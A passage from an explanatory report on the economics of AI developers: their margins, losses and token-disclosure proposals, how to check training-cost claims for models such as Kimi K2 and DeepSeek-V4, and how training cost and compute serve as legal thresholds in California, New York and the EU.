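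A company that buys its chips also has to decide how many years to spread the cost over. Suppose it has $20 billion of revenue a year, spends $30 billion on chips to serve its customers and has $2 billion a year of other serving costs. If it expects the chips to last six years, it records a chip cost of $5 billion a year and has a gross margin of 65%. If it expects them to last three years, the annual chip cost doubles to $10 billion and the margin falls to 40%.

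The expected lifetime of equipment has barely affected Anthropic's results so far, because the company has owned so little of it. Tully puts its capital expenditure at $482 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion for compute and infrastructure. Cloud companies own most of the chips, and their estimates of how long chips last affect Anthropic only through the prices they charge. This is starting to change, as Anthropic plans to buy chips for some data centres that other companies will operate. The cost of leased equipment normally can't be spread over longer than the lease, so Anthropic will have to spread the cost of the Broadcom leases over five years at most.

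Headlines often put costs side by side with future commitments, which are not yet costs. In the days after Anthropic's filing, Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Tully counted $630 billion under seven contracts, of which $441 billion (70%) could not be canceled by Anthropic. The amended filing then gave a total of $895.4 billion, with some commitments running to 2045. According to 龙, OpenAI disclosed commitments of about $665 billion at the end of 2025, most of them off its balance sheet.

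The most useful figure in the amendment may be the $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would take in $67.8 billion in that time, so even a pause in growth would leave revenue $2 billion short of the amount due. Customers have committed to pay Anthropic much less. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

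### Losses that cost no cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that $94.3 billion of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and similar contracts. Anthropic's value had risen, so the shares it owed these investors were worth more. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, though the company pays no cash. Little of the net loss therefore reflects the cost of AI. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the same period.

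The headline on Zitron's article has a similar problem. OpenAI's net loss grew nearly eightfold in 2025, from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion, but its operating loss grew only 2.4-fold and its revenue 3.5-fold. The net loss grew faster than the operating loss mainly because it included a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' rights to shares.

OpenAI's net loss fell from $60.35 billion to $38.53 billion because it assigned part of the loss to other investors with a stake in its business, which is the usual meaning of "noncontrolling interests". Zitron also writes that OpenAI lowered the figure by removing costs, but it did not remove any. For questions about what AI costs, the operating loss of $20.92 billion is the best of the three figures.

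Cash figures can mislead in the other direction. OpenAI used $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026, less than its operating loss of $9.3 billion. Pay in shares explains $2.3 billion of the gap. Some of the rest may be unpaid bills, since OpenAI already owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025.

### Whether developers lose money on each answer

The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic show that both companies earn more from the answers they sell than it costs to provide them, at least on average. OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and 61 cents in early 2026. Anthropic's was 15 cents in the first half of 2026. These figures contradict a claim often made by people who doubt that AI companies can survive, which is that they lose money on every answer they sell.

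The main reason for doubt is that each company decides how to divide its computing between customers and research. For OpenAI's gross profit of $5.57 billion to become a loss, more than half of what Microsoft charged it for research in 2025 would have to be mislabelled spending on serving customers. That is hard to believe of a company with such a large research programme.

Anthropic would not show a loss on serving customers, however its computing is divided between serving and research. Even if all of it had gone to serving, computing would have cost 55 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If the cloud companies kept half of what their customers paid for Claude, and that came to another 20 cents per dollar of total revenue, Anthropic would still have 25 cents left.

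Even if the average answer makes money, some answers can lose it. Answers to free users bring in nothing except what OpenAI may earn from the advertisements it has begun testing. Subscribers who pay a flat fee can also use more than their fee covers. Anthropic earns 21% of its revenue from subscriptions, and its most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month. If serving costs 15% of list price, a subscriber on that plan would have to use more than $1,300 of tokens a month, measured at list price, before Anthropic lost money. That is about 67 million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million. A programmer running several agents all day might use that many, but most subscribers surely don't.

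The cost of one more answer also depends on spare capacity. It is almost nothing when Anthropic has already paid for servers that would otherwise be idle, but when the servers are full, Anthropic has to buy expensive short-term computing. Between the second and third quarters, its computing bill grew by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with 80 cents of extra computing, up from 32 cents between the first and second quarters. Some of the increase in computing was for research, but the margin on new sales had probably become much thinner.

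Critics have better evidence for their claim that OpenAI as a whole loses money. In 2025 the company spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Most of the extra spending was on research. That spending doesn't rise when a customer asks another question, but OpenAI would lose customers if it stopped research for long. Selling more answers helps to pay for the research only if each answer brings in more than it costs to produce. Otherwise, it adds to the losses.

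### The case for reporting tokens

Neither company's accounts show how many tokens it sold. Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, want the SEC to require AI developers to report the number of tokens they process for customers, along with the revenue and cost per token. They also want Anthropic to disclose how much of its contracted computing capacity suppliers have delivered and how much is in use. They base their proposal on the rules for American oil and gas producers, who must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of producing a barrel.

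Investors can't tell from Anthropic's published third-quarter accounts whether its computing cost per token rose or fell, but they could if they knew how much the number of tokens grew. Revenue grew 47% and computing costs grew 77%. If the number of tokens also grew 47%, revenue per token was unchanged and computing cost per token rose 21%, which would mean Anthropic has a cost problem. If the number of tokens doubled, revenue per token fell 27% and computing cost per token fell 11%, which would mean Anthropic is becoming more efficient while competition pushes its prices down even faster.

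Strauss and O'Reilly also object that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft or how much it earns through each of them. These companies sell Claude, supply its computing and finance Anthropic. Anthropic had not filed these computing contracts either, although SEC rules require companies to disclose contracts on which their business substantially depends. Strauss and O'Reilly think existing rules could largely fix these omissions, but that reporting tokens would need a new standard.

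The standard would be difficult to write because tokens vary much more than barrels of oil do. Output from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs five times as much as output from Sonnet 5.5, and cached input costs far less than either. The average price per token would therefore fall whenever customers ran more agents that reread old text, even if no listed price had changed. Strauss and O'Reilly propose a common definition of a token, which would help with differences between tokenizers. A useful report would also have to list new input, cached input and output separately, and preferably separate large models from small ones.

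More detail would make the figures more useful to investors, but also to competitors. A rival that knew what Anthropic spent to serve each model could work out how far it would have to cut its own prices to make Anthropic lose money. Large customers could use the same figures to demand bigger discounts, and cloud companies could use them to ask for a larger share of sales. Rivals could use figures on spare capacity to see when Anthropic was short of chips and least able to take on new customers.

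These objections apply much more strongly to publishing costs for individual models than to publishing company-wide token counts some weeks after each quarter. In 2025 DeepSeek voluntarily published more than that, giving its token counts and number of servers for a single day, though it was not trying to sell shares at the time. Company-wide totals would still let investors distinguish falling prices from rising costs, without revealing the margin on any one model, which is the figure a rival would most like to have.

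## How to check a new cost or price claim

Company accounts seldom show what a single model cost, so readers have to check most new claims against whatever the developer or a journalist has published. The best-known claims since GPT-4 show where these figures tend to mislead. The table uses the grades of evidence given at the beginning.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out | Who produced it | Grade of evidence |
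|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, $40 million | Final run: hardware wear and electricity | Experiments, staff, buildings | Cottier and colleagues | Outside estimate, based on a leak |
| GPT-4, $78 million | Final run at cloud prices | Experiments, staff | Stanford HAI | Outside estimate, based on a leak |
| DeepSeek-V3, $5.6 million | Final run at an assumed $2 rent | Research, experiments, staff | DeepSeek | Recomputable |
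| DeepSeek's servers, $1.6 billion | Purchase of about 50,000 chips with servers | Any link to one model | SemiAnalysis | Outside estimate |
| R1, $294,000 | Training added to V3 | V3 itself, experiments, staff | DeepSeek | Recomputable |
| s1, under $50 | One 26-minute run | Qwen, Gemini, unused examples | Press, from the s1 paper | Recomputable |
| MiniMax-M1, $534,700 | Three weeks of reinforcement learning | All earlier training | MiniMax | Recomputable |
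| o3, $20 to $201 per puzzle | Tokens at another model's list price | OpenAI's own costs | ARC Prize | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek's 545% margin | One day's chip rent against theoretical sales | Discounts, free use, research | DeepSeek | Recomputable cost, hypothetical revenue |
| V4-Flash, 3 cents per task | Customers' bill at July 2026 prices | DeepSeek's own costs | Artificial Analysis | Outside estimate from list prices |
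| OpenAI's 43% gross margin | Cost of revenue in 2025 | Research, perhaps some free use | OpenAI | Audited, but known from a leak |
| Anthropic's 85% gross margin | Cost of revenue in early 2026 | Research | Anthropic | Unaudited accounts |

DeepSeek stated the limits of its V3 and R1 figures, but much of the press left them out, and even specialists could miss them. Interconnects quoted DeepSeek's exclusions only in an edit to its article, after a reader pointed them out.

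OpenAI disclosed no cost for GPT-4 and no price for the o3 preview, so outsiders supplied the numbers. OpenAI drew less criticism for withholding these figures than DeepSeek did for disclosing one. SemiAnalysis could call the $6 million headline wrong because DeepSeek had published a figure to check. A widely criticized figure may therefore still be more reliable than one nobody can examine.

### The procedure

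1. Find the first source. Follow the citations back to whoever produced the number and read the sentences around it, because that is where a developer usually states what it left out.

2. Name the quantity. A training figure may cover the last stage, the final run, the whole programme or the purchase of a cluster. A price figure may be a price per token or a cost per task. If the source doesn't say which, the figure can't yet be compared with anything.

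3. Recompute the GPU-hours. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek reported for V3, on H800s or H100s,

 GPU-hours ≈ 4,900 × active parameters (billions) × training tokens (trillions)

At $2 per GPU-hour, training costs just under $10,000 per billion parameters per trillion tokens. If the developer gives its own GPU-hours, a reader can calculate the speed they imply and compare it with the 30 to 45% of a chip's 16-bit peak that large runs commonly reach. For reinforcement learning, the developer's GPU-hours are a better basis for the cost than a formula based on parameters and tokens.

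4. Vary the rental rate. Use a low and a high rate for that type of chip at the time of the run.

5. Add the base model, any teacher models and the experiments. Published guesses for experiments run from a fifth of the final run's computation to four times as much.

6. Match the comparison. Both models need the same kind of figure, the same rental rate and roughly the same ability, and their release dates should be close.

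7. Look for accounts or independent prices. Accounts give an upper limit on what a model can have cost, and other hosts' prices give a rough check on what it costs to serve.

The fifth step is becoming more important as developers build on one another's models. Fortune (2026) reports that the programming company Cursor used Kimi, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, to help build its Composer 2 agent. Thinking Machines, another American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Anyone who gives a cost figure for either product should mention that Kimi was used to develop it.

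Some efficiency claims fail at the second step because they aren't about cost. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports "an approximately 2.5x improvement in overall scaling efficiency" over K2. That figure measures how much quality the developer gets from a given amount of computation. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2, so training it on the same amount of text would cost more than three times as much.

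For a price claim, a token count replaces the third, fourth and fifth steps. The cost of a typical task is the sum of its new input, cached input and output tokens, each multiplied by its list price. The estimate should be labelled with the effort setting and the date. In July 2026, Fortune compared Kimi K3's output price of $15 per million tokens with $50 for Anthropic's Fable and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. The comparison with Fable holds up well, since Fable's price was 3.3 times K3's and Artificial Analysis found that it cost 3.7 times as much per task. But the DeepSeek price more than doubled within five weeks.

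Guessing a seller's costs from a low price is risky. Epoch AI inferred from the price of DeepSeek's R1 model that the company was serving it "with very little gross margin". Weeks later, DeepSeek published figures that implied a wide margin at that price.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and its $4.6 million

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, on 6 November 2025. CNBC reported that it had cost $4.6 million to train, citing "a source familiar with the matter", and said it could not verify the figure (quoted in Willison (2025), *Kimi K2 Thinking*). Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said in a Reddit Q&A a few days later that the figure "is not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv (2025), *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

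The figure comes from an anonymous report, the weakest grade of evidence, and the report doesn't specify what the figure includes. Yang did not say whether the figure was too high or too low.

The reported figure can be checked against the model's size. Moonshot built K2 Thinking from Kimi K2, which it had released in July. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report, gives about 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion training tokens and H800 chips, the type DeepSeek used. At V3's speed, one pretraining run would take about 2.4 million GPU-hours and cost $4.8 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The reported figure is only 5% lower. K2 also has half as many attention heads (the parallel units that relate tokens to one another) as V3, so it does less of the computation that the formula ignores. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to $4.6 million or $4.7 million.

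The agreement is closer than this method can reliably produce. V3's training used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic, but Moonshot avoided 8-bit calculation for K2 because early tests suggested a risk to quality. Moonshot also had the chips recalculate some intermediate results to save memory. To match V3's speed, K2's chips would have needed to average 35% of their 16-bit peak. Meta reached that level with a dense model, but doing so is harder with a mixture of experts. At 25%, the run would have taken 3.3 million GPU-hours and cost $6.7 million.

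The rental rate matters about as much. In the first half of 2025, the cheapest one-year contracts for H100s cost about $1.80 per GPU-hour, while SemiAnalysis' market average in July was $2.79. At those rates, 2.4 million GPU-hours cost between $4.3 million and $6.7 million.

The calculation shows that $4.6 million is a believable rental price for K2's final pretraining run, but not that this is what the source meant. The source may have done the same sum from Moonshot's published numbers, in which case the match is no evidence. Or the $4.6 million may cover only the extra training that turned K2 into K2 Thinking, in which case pretraining and the extra training together would have cost about $9.4 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, $4.6 million would buy 2.3 million GPU-hours for the extra training, nearly 16 times what DeepSeek used for R1 but only a third of what Reflection may have used on reinforcement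 learning for its Beam model.

Neither reading includes the research Yang mentioned, and the K2 report gives little information about how much there was. It describes two series of experiments on the number of experts and attention heads, with runs of up to about 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²¹ FLOP takes around 800 GPU-hours, so a hundred would cost only about $160,000. The "major part" was probably larger trials, abandoned work and salaries. Moonshot also used a language model to rewrite some of the training text and its own earlier models to write example answers, and both add to the cost.

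Commentators drew large conclusions from the $4.6 million figure. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) quotes an analyst who saw a "cliff-like drop" in the training costs of Chinese models. K2 is poor evidence for such a drop, because at equal speed its pretraining needed only 9% fewer GPU-hours than V3's. It had slightly fewer active parameters, though it trained on slightly more text. An article published by United Nations University conceded that the figure was unverified but still said that the "Compute Moat", the advantage of owning the most chips, was evaporating. According to Fortune, Moonshot raised $2 billion the following May, more than 400 times the reported training cost. That money also has to pay for serving customers and building later models, but Moonshot evidently expected to need far more than the cost of one training run.

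The Star also reports a calculation that K2 Thinking was six to ten times cheaper to use than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The calculation compares API prices, so the saving per task may have been smaller. Users had complained that the model was slow to answer, and Yang said Moonshot would make later versions more token-efficient.

### An estimate for DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's V4 models have no official training cost to check, so an outsider has to make their own estimate. The developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the number of parameters and training tokens for both models, but its account of pretraining gives no GPU-hours or dollar figure.

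| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Computation | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPU-hours at V3's speed | 7.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Cost at $1.70 per GPU-hour | $13.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Cost at $2.00 | $15.7 million | $4.0 million |
| Cost at $2.35 | $18.5 million | $4.8 million |

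The lowest and highest rates are for one-year H100 contracts in October 2025 and March 2026, in the months before DeepSeek released the preview. They may be the wrong rates, because DeepSeek doesn't name the chip in its description of the pretraining setup, and it tested one of its new communication methods on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

The largest uncertainty is how much useful work the chips did per hour. If they did half as much as they had for V3, V4-Pro's run would cost $31 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek reports several changes, some of which slowed training and some of which sped it up. A new way of connecting the model's layers added 6.7% to the running time of the training stage DeepSeek measured, which would add about $1 million if it applied to the whole run. Better overlap between communication and calculation saved time.

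DeepSeek also had trouble with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. It dealt with them by returning to an earlier point in training and continuing for a while in a mode that was about 20% slower. It calls the total delay from this method negligible, but it doesn't say how much work it lost to the simple rollbacks it tried first. Moonshot reported no loss spikes for K2.

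Post-training adds to the cost. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then used more than ten of them as teachers for the final model. If there were ten, and each took as many GPU-hours as R1, adjusted for V4-Pro's larger size, they would cost $3.9 million in total. Reinforcement learning on the scale of Beam's would cost at least $14 million. If experiments cost between a fifth and four times as much as the final run, they add $3 million to $63 million. Using the $3.9 million figure for post-training, the total is between $23 million and $83 million, before salaries.

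That range is wide, but it rules out some claims. A report that V4-Pro's final run cost $2 million would imply that H100s ran at almost three times their 16-bit peak. A report of $500 million could be true only if it counted much more than training this one model. DeepSeek's reported spending on servers and equipment from January to July 2026 was about $1.6 billion, roughly a hundred times the central estimate for V4-Pro's final run.

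The estimate also allows a fair comparison with V3. V4-Flash's pretraining took 24% less computation than V3's, although DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as much text. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model beats that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a new base model that was "fully on par" with V4-Pro's in DeepSeek's internal evaluations. V4.1-Flash has at most 16 billion active parameters, so if DeepSeek trained it on a similar amount of text, its run cost about a third as much as V4-Pro's.

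### What only an insider can verify

Anyone can download V4-Pro and count its parameters. The other inputs are much harder to check from outside.

| Input | What an outsider can do | What an inspector with access could use |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | Judge whether the number is plausible | Training data, logs and saved copies of the model |
| GPU-hours | Estimate them to within a factor of about two | Records of every job on the cluster |
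| Price of the chips | Look up market rents | Contracts and invoices |
| Failed runs and experiments | Guess from other developers' practice | The same job records |
| Teacher models | Rely on the developer's description | Data records and bills from other developers |
| Staff | Count the authors | Payroll and time records |

The number of training tokens matters especially because the whole estimate scales with it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) show in *OPEN-1B* what it would take to prove a token count. Their company, Gensyn, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and released the pretraining data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) every 100 steps. An auditor can repeat any step of the pretraining on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published one, bit for bit.

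Publishing the data and recipe is not normally enough to let others check a training run by repeating it. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips use different orders. Someone who repeats a training step on other hardware therefore can't tell a rounding difference from a false claim. Gensyn's software does every sum in the same order on all chips, which makes it somewhat slower, and feeds in the text in the same order regardless of the number of chips. No single machine could repeat the whole run, so Gensyn wants many independent auditors to check different steps.

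Interconnects argued that V3's cost would have been true at face value if DeepSeek had released its data and code. OPEN-1B comes close to meeting that condition. Commercial developers are unlikely to publish their training data, but an inspector working inside the company could see it without publication. DeepSeek has written training software for V4 that gives the same result each time, partly to make faults easier to find. Donaghy and colleagues point out that this consistency on one machine doesn't carry over to different hardware, but an inspector could use DeepSeek's own hardware.

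Repeating a thousand steps, each from a saved checkpoint, would cost only about $45,000. V4-Pro processed up to 94.4 million tokens per step, which takes about 22 GPU-hours at V3's speed. If DeepSeek had left training steps out of its count, the repeated steps would not match at the points where steps were missing. The inspector would also have to check that the run began with random parameters and not with an existing model.

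Donaghy and colleagues object to checks that give only a probable answer, because a few harmful documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. This objection matters for safety but hardly applies to cost claims, because a few documents add almost nothing to the total cost.

Even a perfect replay proves only how much computation the published run required, not how long the chips took, what they cost, or how many earlier runs the developer threw away. The inspector would need the cluster's job records and the contracts to check those. Full job records would be more useful than the token reports that Strauss and O'Reilly propose for investors, because those reports cover sales to customers, not training.

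Even with complete records, an inspector would have to make some choices, such as how to divide shared costs between models. Suppose V4-Pro and V4-Flash had shared 20 million GPU-hours of experiments, worth $40 million at $2 per GPU-hour. V4-Flash's cost, excluding post-training and salaries, would be $24 million if those hours were divided equally and about $12 million if they were divided in proportion to the size of the final runs. Both totals would be accurate, so the inspector would have to publish the method of division along with the hours.

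## Training cost as a legal threshold in California and New York

A legislature that wants a law to apply above a certain training cost has to decide how to count that cost before anyone trains the model. Lawmakers in California and New York tried to do this in 2024 and 2025 so that safety duties would fall only on the largest developers. Both states now use the amount of computation and the developer's revenue instead of training cost, while the EU relies mainly on computation.

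### SB 1047 and the $100 million floor

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of "covered models" write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model would be covered only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. The developer would reasonably assess this cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

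Under the cloud-price rule, a developer could not avoid the threshold by owning its chips. A $100 million threshold based on Google's own costs would not have covered Gemini Ultra, which cost an estimated $30 million by the amortised method but $191 million at cloud prices.

At the prices of the time, though, the dollar condition added little to the computation condition. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek reported for V3, 10²⁶ operations take 81 million GPU-hours, which cost $162 million at $2 per GPU-hour and $317 million at SemiAnalysis' average for the end of 2024. Any model that met the computation condition would have met the cost condition too, unless rents fell below about $1.23 per GPU-hour. The $100 million threshold would have mattered mainly if computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation threshold but not the dollar amount, which would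 only have risen with inflation, so the law would still not have covered a developer training a new model for less than that amount.

A lower threshold applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model. They became responsible for the result if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. The dollar amount mattered even less here, because that much computation costs about $49 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

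Supporters valued the dollar amounts because they were easy to understand. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* puts them first in its summary, as the way most developers could tell that the bill did not apply to them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to using cost and computation at all. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

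### How New York dropped its cost thresholds

New York's RAISE Act began with the same two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March 2025, counted the cost of computing used in "training a model" but didn't specify which runs that included. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of what the distillation cost. Developers would have reported their total computing cost each year, and the maximum fine was 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones. Reporting a low figure could therefore have helped a developer stay under the cost threshold and reduced its maximum fine.

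The New York State Senate's amended version, which passed, counted only the final training run, valued at the average *published* price of cloud computing in the United States. A distilled model now counted only if its own run cost more than $5 million. The duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Fixed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million replaced the original 5% and 15%, which lowered the fines for anyone who had spent more than $200 million.

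Requiring the calculation to use published prices makes it easier for outsiders to repeat, but those prices probably overstate what large developers pay. In October 2026, the median advertised rate for an H100 was 29% higher than what renters paid specialised cloud companies.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The National Law Review reports that she negotiated a revenue threshold to replace the cost thresholds and match California's newer law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole earlier article, and its new definitions contain neither the $100 million test nor the distillation test. The National Law Review's summary incorrectly lists both tests as part of the amended law. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's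 *What the RAISE Act Does*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The laws that use computation

California enacted its newer law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its definitions, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), nearly match those in New York's final text. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year have heavier duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Both laws count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large group can't avoid these duties by training its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

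The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. The developer must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to the public. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

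The guidelines settle, for computation, many of the questions that cost figures leave open:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Exploratory research |
| Training of any existing weights the model reuses | Training of a teacher model used in distillation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded examples | Failed experiments in making synthetic data |
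| | Evaluations and safety testing |

The result is close to what DeepSeek counted for V3, plus synthetic data. Developers can calculate the total from their chips' running time or from the model's design, if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

Some developers may find even this list hard to apply. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called it "technically infeasible" to isolate the computation used to generate the parts of a synthetic dataset that end up in training. The Commission's rule partly avoids this problem by also counting the computation used to generate discarded examples.

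### DeepSeek-V3 under each law

V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Its stated cost of $5.6 million was an eighteenth of $100 million. SB 1047 would not have applied to it at any reasonable rental price, because its GPU-hours would have to cost $36 each to reach $100 million. Adding the highest guess for the cost of its experiments would bring the total to only $28 million.

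RAISE as passed comes closer to covering V3, whose stated cost was just above the $5 million threshold for distilled models. But that threshold applied only if the model being distilled was a frontier model. GPT-4 would not have qualified, because the leaked figure for its training, 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, was too low. Even if DeepSeek had distilled V3 from a large enough model, it would have needed 18 projects at V3's stated cost to spend $100 million and become a "large developer".

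The same rule would have been harder to apply to R1. Its last training stage cost $294,000, which is below the $5 million threshold, but the total with V3's base model was $5.86 million, which is above it. A lawyer could argue that either figure is the cost of the "final training run".

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act would not have applied to V3 either. In the EU, V3 counts as a general-purpose model, a category that normally starts at 10²³ operations, but the AI Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk. Applying the guidelines' formula for some dense models to V3 would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold for that presumption, because the formula uses the total number of parameters and so treats every expert as active.

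DeepSeek's V4-Pro is much closer to the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, so another 3.1% would put it over. Post-training or attention could easily add that much. Under the 30% margin, DeepSeek could also report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was slightly above the threshold.

### How the answer can change

The next table compares V3 with four invented projects. It assumes V3's speed per chip and a rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

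| Project | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 and final RAISE | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | No | No | Only if designated |
| One model trained in three successive runs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| A company adds 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations to another developer's model, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| A $6 million model distilled from a frontier model, its developer's first | No | Frontier model, but no duties | No | Only if designated |
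| A run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations by a company without revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, with lighter duties | Yes |

Splitting a run exposes a weakness in RAISE's cost definition. The three runs cost $65 million each and $194 million together. If "final training run" means only the last of the three, the model's cost falls below the $100 million threshold, although its total computation is above 10²⁶. A court might well reject that reading. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act make the argument harder to make, because they add the later training to the original run.

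In the third project, the company spends $57 million improving a model somebody else trained. SB 1047 had a threshold for this situation. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that the first developer's computation doesn't count toward the second's total. New York's law uses the same words, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says companies that only host others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes over a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The company in the table uses 29%. R1's extra training took about 5% of V3's GPU-hours, so an outside company that had turned V3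 into R1 would probably have been well below the limit too.

Distillation is the easiest way to stay below a computation threshold. The EU counts the computation used to generate private training examples, but this adds little. Generating the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train smaller models from R1 took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.003% of the European threshold. New York's abandoned $5 million rule was the only one of these tests aimed directly at distilled models, but it would not have covered the ones DeepSeek made from R1, which cost only thousands of dollars each.

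The date can also matter under a cost test. If New York had used one-year contract rates, a run of V3's size would have cost $4.7 million in October 2025 and $6.6 million in March 2026. A distilled model that needed the same GPU-hours would have been below the threshold in October and above it in March.

### Cost, computation or revenue

The best argument for a cost test is that a company that can spend $100 million on one run can also afford a safety team and an auditor. The company also knows its budget before it starts. But calculating the cost requires knowing the amount of computation, the speed of the chips and a rental price, so a cost test has all the difficulties of a computation test plus the uncertainty of the rental market. The test also becomes weaker as training gets cheaper. If the cost of a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a model that costs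 $100 million today can be matched for about $6 million in two years.

Computation can be measured without knowing any prices, and the amount is the same whether a developer rents or owns its chips. Developers can estimate it before training, which lets a regulator act before a model is released. The main objection, which Newsom made, is that computation measures the size of a project and not the danger of the result. V3 appeared three months after he vetoed SB 1047 and competed with the leading American models on a thirtieth of the bill's computation threshold. This shows how far below the threshold a strong model could fall, though not that V3 was dangerous.

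Computation is also hard to check from outside, but the EU is better placed to check it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers let it demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Revenue is the easiest of the three to verify, since large companies have audited accounts. It is a sensible way to decide who can bear the heavier duties, but it gives no information about the model. A well-funded start-up could train the largest model in the world and face only the lighter duties until the year after its sales passed $500 million. DeepSeek earned about $7 million in 2025, so unless the revenue of affiliates such as High-Flyer brought the total above the threshold, it would have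 faced only the lighter duties in 2026, even with a model above 10²⁶ operations. Accounting choices can also matter. If customers pay $550 million through cloud companies that keep a fifth of it, the developer is above the threshold under gross reporting and below it under net reporting. The laws refer to "gross revenues", which favours the larger figure but may not settle the question.

Using computation to decide which models are covered and revenue to decide how heavy a developer's duties are seems better than New York's original design, because neither number depends on the price of a GPU-hour. It still leaves out efficient models like V3. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1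 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify it. A power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, would let California reach a model like V3, but a developer could not be sure in advance whether the law applied, because the state would first have to judge the finished model.

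## How price competition affects spending on safety

California's and New York's laws require large developers to publish safety plans but don't set a minimum budget for carrying them out. A developer's spending on testing its models, studying their behaviour and preventing misuse depends on its sales, its investors and how long it will delay releasing a finished model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all lowered prices in 2026, which can leave less money for this work. But in the best-documented cases of developers shortening tests or weakening safety commitments, the pressure came from competition to release better models, and most of those cases happened before these price cuts.

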